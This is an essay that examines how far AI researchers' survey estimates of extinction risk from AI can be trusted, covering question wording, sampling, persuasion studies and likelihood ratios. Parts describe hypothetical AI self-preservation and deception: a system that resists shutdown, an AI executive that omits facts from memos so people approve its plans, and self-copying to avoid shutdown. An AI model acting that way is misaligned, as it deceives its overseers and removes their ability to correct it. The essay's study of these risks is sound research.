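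AI may also be harder to predict than other subjects. Alexander describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts. The users beat a formula based on how often similar things had happened, but their advantage was smaller on the 56 questions about AI. Those questions might simply have been more difficult.

More evidence of this kind will come slowly. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute introduced its monthly expert panel only in November 2025, so it's too early to tell how well the panel's members predict events several years ahead.

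### Does an error about pace change the risk?

Researchers have erred in both directions, so this record gives little reason to adjust our researcher's 5% either way. Someone worried about AI could cite mathematics and ChatGPT as evidence that researchers underestimate the technology, and raise the figure. A sceptic could cite Angry Birds and the programmers who were slower with AI, and lower it.

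The tournament offers a rough test of whether either correction is reasonable. If people who forecast well in the short run also tended to give higher estimates of extinction risk, we would have some reason to raise the others' estimates. The institute found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about various long-term risks were all close to zero, so nobody can currently claim that better forecasters tend to agree with them. A modest relationship could have gone unnoticed, because only 38 questions had resolved and many of them were not about AI.

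A simpler reason for caution is that nearly all the known results concern what AI can do and when, which is only one of the five judgments behind our researcher's estimate. In the imagined calculation, she reached 5% by giving each of the five a 55% chance of going badly. If she concludes from the record that she expected capabilities to advance much too slowly, and raises that chance to 90%, her estimate rises to about 8%.

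The other four judgments might change too, and it isn't obvious which way. Faster progress could give developers less time to find faults, or better tools for finding them. If she also lowered the chance that training would produce unintended goals from 55% to 35%, her answer would be back at about 5%. Her original answer would then have been right, even though two of the judgments behind it were badly wrong.

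## How much thought lies behind the answers in surveys?

Our researcher typed her 5 into a real questionnaire from October 2023, and no later round seems to have replaced it. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but a year later it still described the results as "coming soon". In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the extinction question to 241 language models and still compared their answers with the human ones from 2023. At least one newer poll asks about policy instead. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers polled favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

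For their 2023 survey, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues looked up everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,778 of them (15%) answered at least one question. In the invitation, they said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". They paid respondents $50 regardless of how carefully they answered.

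Nearly everyone answered two questions about catastrophe. For the first, they were asked to assume that HLMI will exist, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second was the question about extinction or disempowerment that our researcher answered. Grace and colleagues assigned its three versions at random.

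| Question | Respondents | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or similar from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The averages are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high probabilities. News reports mostly quoted the 5%.

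### How much they had thought about it

The survey also asked everyone how much thought they had given to the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". AI Impacts lists the five options, each with an example. The example for the lowest option was "I can't remember thinking about this", and for the next it was that the subject had come up in conversation a few times. The example for the middle option was reading something about it now and again. For "a lot" it was having thought enough to have one's own views, and for "a great deal" it was having a particular interest in the subject.

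Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal". Roughly another 30% chose "a lot", and a little over a fifth chose one of the two lowest options. About 60% therefore didn't claim to have thought enough to have their own views, but nearly all of them gave a probability of extinction.

Even the people at the top of this scale may not be engaged researchers. Someone who has spent years studying how AI would affect wages could truthfully choose "a great deal" without having read Russell or his critics. Asking people which arguments they know, as Severin Field did in a smaller survey, would be more informative.

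People who had thought more gave somewhat higher estimates of the risk. On the extinction questions, the median was 9% for those who chose one of the top two options and 5% for those who chose one of the bottom two. Grace and colleagues report a much larger difference for an "extremely bad" outcome, which 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave more than a 10% chance.

The 71% can't be right, because another table in the same appendix gives the first group a median of 5% for this outcome, so at least half of them answered 5% or less. The figure for the "extremely good" outcome has a similar problem. Only 41% of the group supposedly gave it more than 10%, although their median was 15%. Both contradictions disappear if somebody accidentally swapped the 41 and the 71. The figures for an extremely bad outcome would then be 41% and 34%, which fits well with the 38% for the whole sample.

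The people who had thought more also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome (15% compared with 10%), so they seem to have taken both extremes more seriously. Grace and colleagues point out that we can't tell what caused the difference. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people who are already worried may also think about it more.

### Changing the question

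Grace and colleagues also tested whether wording changed people's answers by giving random groups of respondents different versions of many questions. This can't show whether any one person would contradict themselves, but if most people had already made up their minds, two large random groups should give nearly the same answers.

Respondents' answers about timing depended on how the question was asked. Half were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half were asked for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The first group's answers implied an even chance after 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. Both versions ask for points on the same probability curve, so a respondent who already had a curve in mind could have used it to answer either one. Perhaps seeing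 "40 years" made a long wait seem normal, much as seeing a price of $100,000 made people think of expensive cars such as Mercedes.

The gap between forecasts for two descriptions of what AI might achieve was even larger. The combined forecast gave HLMI an even chance by 2047, but respondents who were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, didn't expect it until 2116. Since jobs consist of tasks, machines that were better and cheaper at every task should be able to do every job. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

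Wording may not be the only cause. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. This might have made them think harder about the obstacles, in which case the later date could be the better one. But if briefly thinking about specific jobs can add decades to a forecast, the people who answered about HLMI probably hadn't thought about them.

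Of the 2,752 people who answered questions about timing, 206 gave at least one impossible set of answers, in which a milestone was less likely to be reached by a later date than by an earlier one, such as a 30% chance within ten years and a 20% chance within twenty. Grace and colleagues removed these answers. Only about one respondent in thirteen made this mistake, but machine learning researchers use probabilities all the time, so they seem more likely to have been hasty than ignorant of how probabilities work.

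The wording alone can't explain the shift towards earlier dates after ChatGPT, though, because even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

The answers about extinction also seem to depend on the wording, although the medians are all 5% or 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction. For example, a terrorist might use an obedient system to design a virus. The question about loss of control should therefore have drawn lower answers than the general one, but it drew higher ones. On the question about loss of control, 51% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 47% on the general question. This difference might be luck, but the averages were 19.4% and 16.2%, and a gap that large would occur less than one time in a hundred if the wording had no effect. The 2022 survey had the same pattern.

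Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, some of the people who got the general question left a large part of the risk out of their estimates because they didn't think of loss of control. Someone who had studied the arguments would be unlikely to overlook it. The 100-year limit, by contrast, did lower the average, as it should.

The first row of the table is stranger, because it involves the same people as the other three. They gave an "extremely bad" outcome an average of 9%, little more than half of what they gave when asked directly about extinction or disempowerment. Yet they had just assumed that HLMI would exist, which should if anything raise the risk, and "extremely bad" covers extinction along with anything else as terrible. Some may have counted disempowerment as merely "on balance bad". Dividing 100% among five outcomes may also have lowered their answers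 by reminding them of everything else that could happen, which filling in a single box doesn't do.

Respondents seem to have had thoughts both for and against taking concerns about AI seriously, and the question may have determined which ones they used. After reading a summary of Russell's argument, 54% of those asked said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But when asked in a different question how far people's concerns about future AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said to a large extent or almost entirely.

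### One in twenty, or one in twenty million

The most extreme effect of this kind appears in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, who organised the 2022 forecasting tournament. They asked college graduates, not AI researchers, to estimate the risk of extinction from AI. Some of the graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower by a factor of almost a million. If our researcher's 5% fell by a factor of a million, it would become 1 in 20 million.

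AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that researchers' answers are so fragile. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million, but feels she should enter a whole number, would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. Around half of the respondents gave 10% or more, and it is hard to believe that they all meant minuscule numbers. People who had thought more about the subject, and had presumably come across other small probabilities, gave slightly higher answers rather than much lower ones. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found the effect, and nobody has shown that the "1 in X" answers are more accurate. The lightning example may have pushed people's estimates down just as arbitrarily as a percentage box pulls them up.

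The first two reasons are strong. Grace and colleagues also suggest that technical training may protect researchers, but this is less convincing because training didn't stop the textbook writers from choosing bad sample sizes. Showing the lightning example to a random half of the next survey's respondents would be a cheap way to test this. The effect could be thousands of times smaller than it was for the graduates and still matter. If the median fell only from 5% to 0.5%, anyone who quotes the survey would have to explain which figure they meant.

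### What worries them most

A survey from University College London (UCL) seems to contradict all of this. Tech Brew (2025) reports that it reached more than 4,200 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Of these, 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, and 9% thought the opposite. The survey also asked respondents to say in their own words what worried them most about AI.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes how she and her colleagues sorted 3,718 of these replies by hand. Only 3.4% were about existential risk, and Karanam answers the question in her title with "Our survey suggests not". The most common topic was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by careless or inappropriate use, misinformation and jobs. Another 4.0% of replies were about keeping AI aligned or under control, and 1.0% were about humans losing their power to act. Even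 if both of these groups are generously counted as being about existential risk, the total is only about 8%.

But a person's greatest worry doesn't show how likely she thinks a disaster is. If you asked homeowners what worried them most about their house, most would probably mention the damp or the mortgage and very few would mention fire, though they still buy fire insurance. A researcher who thinks AI is already filling the internet with lies and has a 5% chance of ending humanity could reasonably say the lies worry her most, because they are happening now and she may feel she can do something about them.

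In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked highest, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The scenario in which a powerful AI causes a catastrophe because its goals were badly set ranked seventh by extreme concern. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, and they also ranked their worries much as the UCL researchers did, so the two surveys are compatible.

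One advantage of UCL's open question is that it doesn't suggest extinction to respondents, so the replies show what researchers already had on their minds. For most of them, it was something else. This fits with how few of the 2023 respondents had a particular interest in smarter-than-human machines. Many of the people who type 5 when asked about extinction would probably never have raised the subject themselves. The UCL replies are weaker evidence about any individual, since someone who had studied the arguments closely could still worry more about propaganda.

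UCL's sample may also be less representative. AI Impacts, which admittedly has a rival survey to defend, puts UCL's response rate at 4%.

### Who stayed away

Some researchers think that AI Impacts' sample leans towards worried people. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from a doomer's perspective and that some required him to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions didn't include any explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She suspects that other busy people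 did the same, leaving a sample of junior researchers and people keen to be heard. Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat.

AI Impacts replies that most people couldn't have avoided the survey because of its views on extinction, since the invitation didn't mention the subject. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, as Dietterich did. But they could see only the first three pages without answering a question, and of those, only the third mentions extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. As for the funders, AI Impacts says money for this kind of work is easy to find, and much of it went on paying respondents to reduce bias.

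Mitchell was right that senior people were less likely to answer. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at 69% of the usual rate. But this made little difference to the results, because 59% of the highly cited respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 58% of all respondents.

The best reply is that respondents who had hardly thought about the subject, and so had little reason to take part because of it, also gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the organisers of an event at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to their audience before it began, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced since 2023, but people who choose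 to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried than most. If such people had dominated the 2023 survey, its median would surely have been higher.

This evidence doesn't show what the other 85% of the researchers think. Comparing citation counts can't identify people who left because they found the questions silly. But probably few people did, because the invitation said little about the survey, so participation bias is unlikely to have produced the 5% figure.

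Dietterich also complained that most respondents were not "performing a careful risk analysis". The replies about participation don't address this, and the best of them supports it. If people who can't remember thinking about the subject, or have only chatted about it, give the same median as everyone else, then worried activists didn't create the 5%, but people can also arrive at 5% with hardly any thought. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates, but thinks they are still worth having because people had often assumed that nobody working in AI was worried.

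Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, makes a related complaint about an estimate by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. She objects that the number "sounds scientific" but has no data behind it. Our researcher's 5 has no data behind it either. But the head of alignment science has spent years on the question and our researcher has spent a few seconds, so Dietterich's complaint applies only to our researcher.

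### Why the answer is usually 5%

The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Two of the extinction questions appeared in both 2022 and 2023, and their medians didn't change either. This suggests a stable belief but doesn't establish one, because people like round numbers, and a median can stay on a popular one while opinions on either side of it shift a good deal.

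According to Grace and colleagues, 48% of respondents in 2022 gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. In 2023, only 38% did, and the average answer fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5% because so many people chose that number. About 20% of respondents in 2023 gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and presumably most of them answered exactly 5%. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% in 2022, the median would have doubled to 10%.

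Something like this explains why the median answer was 10% for the question about losing control and 5% for the general one. The share of people who answered at least 10% was 51% for the first question and 47% for the second. Because these shares are just above and just below half, a difference of four percentage points looked like a doubling of the risk. The gap between the median of 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less may be exaggerated in the same way.

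Zhang and colleagues' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that offered the same five outcomes to authors from two of the same conferences. The median for "extremely bad" was 2% rather than 5%.

A stable median wouldn't show that individual researchers have stable beliefs, because each survey reaches mostly different people. If every respondent picked 1, 5 or 20 at random, the median would be 5 every year. A better test would be to ask the same people again several months later and see how many gave roughly the same answer.

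Most respondents gave at least 5%. A habit of choosing round numbers can explain why people typed 5 instead of 4 or 6, but not why those who found the idea absurd wouldn't type 0, which is just as round. Many respondents probably had a vague attitude, such as "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and looked for a number to match it, much as Alexander suspects they chose a number of years to match how hard a task sounded. The attitude may be sincere and fairly stable. It counts against the claim that researchers generally dismiss the risk, but 2% or 10% would express it about as well as 5%.

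Researchers might also be reluctant to rule out anything unfamiliar, even if they know nothing about AI that justifies the caution. A survey could check this by asking the same people for the chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity this century, which astronomers know to be tiny. If many of them answered 5% for the asteroid too, we would have much less reason to take their 5% for AI seriously.

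## What happens when researchers study the arguments?

Most people who say that the ball costs ten cents drop that answer once they add the two prices. Researchers can test a snap judgment about AI in a similar way, by studying the arguments and seeing whether their answer changes. If our researcher's 5 was skilled intuition, it should stay roughly the same after a month of reading Russell and his critics, because the reading would mostly give her reasons for something she had already recognised. If the 5 came from how the question sounded, her answer might change to 0.5 or 30.

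This test is imperfect because people's reactions to an argument depend on more than its quality. Someone who has told colleagues for years that the risk is silly may keep her estimate at 1% despite an argument she can't answer, while someone else may accept a bad argument because the speaker is fluent. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* describes an experiment in which people moved further towards their opponent's view when they believed the opponent was an AI. This is only a correlation, and agreeing with an opponent may have influenced whether people thought the opponent was an AI. Either way, a change of mind doesn't show that the first view was worthless or that the second is better.

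Averages can also hide changes. If half a group moves up by ten points and the other half moves down by ten, the average stays the same. Another useful check is therefore whether people who study the same arguments end up closer together, as they should if the arguments contain information that their first answers lacked.

### Five minutes of reading

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contacted 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 responded. The survey asked how well they knew four terms from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. One safety term was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. Omohundro's chess computer, with its drive to keep itself running, is an example.

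Of the respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard of it but knew nothing more about it. The paper's abstract gives the impression that only 21% had heard of the term, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. The remaining 16% knew a little about it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AI, an idea close to instrumental convergence. Some respondents were also unfamiliar with terms outside safety, as 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic from machine learning textbooks.

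Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were slightly less likely to agree that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated". The correlation was -0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers.

A few people may account for much of that correlation. Field's percentages for each occupation are consistent with eight safety researchers among 86 people, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. If they scored two points higher than everyone else on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and familiarity scores had a standard deviation of 1.4, the gap between these eight people and the rest would produce a correlation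 of about -0.18, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else's answers.

The survey also included an experiment in which respondents rated nine statements about AI, read a randomly assigned passage that took less than five minutes, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Russell, one came from Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, and one came from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid near-future scenario. The baseline was a news article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention extinction. Respondents became slightly more worried on average, but Field couldn't distinguish the change from chance, and the passages had similar effects.

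Field takes this resistance as a sign that people hold coherent and robust worldviews. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the study could have missed even a moderate effect. A five-minute excerpt also isn't enough to turn a snap judgment into a considered one. Some readers gave reasons for being unmoved. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to extending a trend line into the future. Whether or not their objections are good, these readers had at least engaged with the passage.

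### An hour of conversation

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Almost all came from the submission lists of two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked them to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, and then put two arguments to them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. For example, if people had to approve the AI executive's plans from a one-page memo, the AI might leave out whatever would make them refuse.

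At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 97 researchers called the first argument valid, and 55 called the second valid. More than half of the researchers had never heard of AI alignment, the field that studies the first problem, but 30 of them still accepted the argument. Those who rejected the arguments often said that normal development would solve the problem, that testing would catch it, or that nobody would write the system's objective that way.

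Some of their views shifted during the hour. Thirty people said at some point that AI able to do any human job would never exist, but nine of them also estimated when it would arrive. The analysts checked four of these nine cases, and in all four the estimate came after the denial. The two answers are hard to reconcile as one settled view.

Of the 58 people who said whether they had changed their mind about anything, 24 (41%) said they had. This share is too high, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed very unlikely to say yes. If none of the other 39 changed their minds, the true figure would be 25%. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 people who received follow-up questions replied. Just over half of them (42) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work.

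These results are much stronger than Field's, but a lasting effect on someone's beliefs doesn't necessarily mean they became more worried. Among the people who had accepted the first argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some may have remained unconvinced but found a new subject interesting. Nobody asked the researchers for a probability of catastrophe before and after the interviews, so we can't tell how far a number like our researcher's 5 would have moved, or in which direction.

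The format may explain part of the difference, since an interviewer, unlike a printed passage, can answer each person's own objections. Research on conspiracy theories, a very different subject, supports this. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI substantially and durably weakened people's belief in them.

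The people who agreed to an interview may also have been easier to influence. Gates didn't mention AI safety in the invitation, which should have reduced the number who agreed because of that topic. But the response rate was very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people, who may be more open to a new argument or more inclined to tell an interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile.

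### Months of debate

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gave people far longer to persuade each other, from June to October. Participants wrote down their reasons, read other people's and could earn money for being persuasive. But few of them changed their minds, even among the most active, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

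Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been methodically weighing evidence by the rules of probability. They find it less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody can check the forecast for decades. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

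Some participants had a more mundane explanation. One recalled, in a comment on the announcement, waiting more than a week for most replies and forgetting their own reasoning by the time one arrived. Alexander suggested that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months discussing them among a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them.

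The organisers tested this objection. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two tried to summarise each other's views.

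By the end, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of this small convergence. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. But one of the six credited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

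Both sides could summarise the other's best arguments well, which suggests they were listening. It is also not unusual for such projects to change few minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars from various adversarial collaborations whether anyone had shifted their beliefs. About 34% reported some updating, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated.

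The 0.12% and 20% forecasts covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so an AI that took control and left most people alive wouldn't count. The two groups were also closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, with medians of 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

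The two sides continued to disagree partly because they differed over which evidence should count. The worried participants would rely on multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. One of the best tests they found together was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents. Someone who distrusts long chains of reasoning won't be moved much by studying another one carefully, and she may be right to distrust them.

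We can't infer from this project how our researcher's 5 would change if she studied the arguments. Its organisers chose people who already disagreed strongly and could defend their views, and most of the sceptics weren't machine learning researchers. The project does show that considered judgments can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so knowing that someone has studied the arguments is little help in predicting her number.

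### An audience and 241 language models

Two results from 2026 are useful for comparison, although neither is evidence about machine learning researchers. At the Harvard event, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause extinction, then answered counterarguments and questions from the host and the audience for about 50 minutes. Most of the audience came from outside academia. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares and the host wrote, compares the answers of 89 people who completed the poll both before and after the event. Their median estimate rose from between 40% and 60% to between 60% and 80%.

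Most people (61%) didn't change their answer, and the changes varied with prior knowledge. Of the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two gave a lower estimate and none gave a higher one. People with little prior knowledge also gained the most confidence. The poll had no comparison group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

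Before the event, a single evening with a persuasive speaker, people who knew more about the subject gave much the same estimates as people who knew less. Afterwards, those who knew less gave higher estimates than those who knew more, the reverse of the pattern in the 2023 survey of AI authors. A better understanding of the arguments would not easily explain why newcomers became more worried than people who had been reading about the subject for much longer.

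In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Julian Kauk tested whether language models' estimates of extinction risk change when the models think for longer without reading anything new. Many models let the user choose how much they reason before answering, so Kauk asked each model the question at every setting it offered, five times each. More reasoning barely changed the estimates, but it widened the range that models gave around them, mostly by raising the top. The top of the range was 2.7 percentage points higher with maximum reasoning than with a medium amount.

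If a person's first answer barely changed after long thought, that might be a sign of skill. Kauk gives a simpler explanation for language models, which is that they are probably repeating what people have written, including published surveys. The models cited surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. A model trained on text in which experts say 5% or 10% can reason for a long time and still return to that figure. A researcher who half-remembers a headline about the same survey might do so too.

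### Who keeps reading?

People who know more about the arguments tend to be somewhat more worried, and this pattern turns up repeatedly. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But, as in the 2023 survey, people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn the arguments.

Suppose 1,000 researchers read a short article about AI catastrophe. Half find it plausible and half don't. Of those who find it plausible, 40% go on to study the subject seriously, compared with 10% of the rest. The group that studies it therefore has 200 worried researchers and 50 unworried ones. If nobody changes their mind, 80% of this group will be worried, compared with 40% of those who didn't study the subject. A survey would find a strong link between study and worry, even though studying the subject didn't make anyone more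 worried.

Studying the arguments could even reduce worry without removing the link between study and worry. If a quarter of the 200 worried people stopped worrying as they learned more, 150 of the 250 engaged researchers (60%) would still be worried, compared with 40% of those who stopped reading. Selection could also have the opposite effect. If some people study the arguments to refute claims that annoy them, selection would hide some of the worry that study causes.

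The experts' 3% in the tournament may reflect who took part and who stayed, as well as expertise. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a passage from the full results that a reader quoted under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and speculated that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

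A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations. The organisers would recruit machine learning researchers who hadn't worked through the arguments, using an invitation that didn't mention catastrophe, and ask for their estimates. They would then pay a random half to spend perhaps twenty hours studying the best arguments and objections, and the other half to spend the same time on an unrelated subject, such as the energy use of data centres. Everyone, including those who dropped out, would give another estimate at the end and again six months later, since the people who quit might be the ones who found the arguments silly. Because the two groups would differ only by chance at the start, a later difference between them would show how studying the arguments affects people's estimates.

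The same experiment could measure selection. At the end, the organisers could offer all participants more reading without pay and record who accepted. If most of the worried participants accepted and most of the unworried ones declined, that would help explain why engaged researchers are more worried than others, regardless of how the first twenty hours affected participants' views.

Varying the order would also help, with some people reading the case for worry first and others reading the objections first. If both groups finished with similar estimates, their answers would probably depend on the arguments themselves. But if each group ended up closer to the side it had read last, a change of mind would be weak evidence about whether the original snap judgment was any good.

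The experiment would need to be much larger than Field's. Kauk calculated that researchers' answers to the extinction question in the 2023 survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. With that much variation, reliably detecting a five-point difference in the final averages would take about 330 people in each half. The experiment would need fewer people if the analysis adjusted for each person's first answer. Comparing first and later answers would also show how many people changed their answers, in which direction, and whether the answers became more similar.

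## How much should a quick dismissal or a quick agreement weigh in a count?

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, so survey readers have to decide without it how much weight to give a quick answer. An answer is good evidence only if it would probably have been different had the facts been different. A fuel gauge that reads full even when the tank is empty is useless, although it is right whenever the tank is full.

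Suppose a researcher dismisses the risk from AI by calling it negligible, as about half of those who answered Michie's takeover question did. To learn anything from her answer, we need to know how likely she was to give it if the risk is low, and how likely if the risk is high. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. If both probabilities are 80%, the ratio is 1 and we learn nothing about the risk from her answer, although she may well be right.

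Any other ratio changes the odds. If we started out thinking low and high risk were equally likely, a dismissal with a ratio of 3 should make us think low risk is three times as likely as high risk, a probability of 75%.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) uses this ratio to work out how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree. He says the layperson can look at the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. He thinks track records may be the most useful, because a prediction that only an expert could make often becomes easy for anyone to check. For example, in 2001 only an expert could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

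If a dismissal of extinction is mistaken, nobody will be left to see that it was, and a snap judgment doesn't come with arguments, so we can weigh it only by how many researchers share it and by their credentials and interests. A researcher who says "certainly not" is better evidence than one who says "probably not" only if researchers say "certainly not" more often when the risk is low, even though confidence impresses people. Likewise, a senior researcher's judgment is better evidence than a junior one's only if it depends more on the actual risk. Numbers don't help if each researcher is equally likely to give the same answer whether the risk is high or low, because each answer then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so do 2,778 of them combined.

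The ratio can differ from 1 only if the researcher's answer depends on evidence about the real risk, such as an argument she couldn't refute or the way systems behaved in her own laboratory. If she has never looked at the arguments, their quality can't influence her answer. Her work still could, but most training runs probably look much the same whether or not later systems will be dangerous, so her ratio is likely to be close to 1.

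### A hundred quick answers and ten considered ones

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of catastrophe is either low, about one in a thousand, or high, about one in five. Researchers who haven't studied the arguments dismiss the risk with a probability of 0.80 if it is low and 0.75 if it is high, and otherwise say they are worried. Each dismissal then favours low risk by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07 to 1, and each statement of worry favours high risk by 0.25/0.20, or 1.25 to 1.

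If a hundred of these researchers answer independently, we can multiply their ratios. With 80 dismissals and 20 expressions of worry, the result is:

(0.80/0.75)^80 × (0.20/0.25)^20 ≈ 2.0

A four-to-one majority for low risk among a hundred researchers is therefore only about twice as likely if the risk is low as if it is high. Someone who began 50% confident that the risk is low should move to 67%.

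Engaged researchers, in this example, dismiss the risk with a probability of 0.70 if it is low and 0.40 if it is high. If seven out of ten of them dismiss it, the result is:

(0.70/0.40)^7 × (0.30/0.60)^3 ≈ 6.3

These ten people provide stronger evidence than the hundred. If only four of the ten dismissed the risk, the same calculation would favour high risk by about 6.8 to 1. Combining the two groups would give 84 dismissals from 110 researchers, or about three-quarters, but the combined evidence would still favour high risk by about 3.4 to 1.

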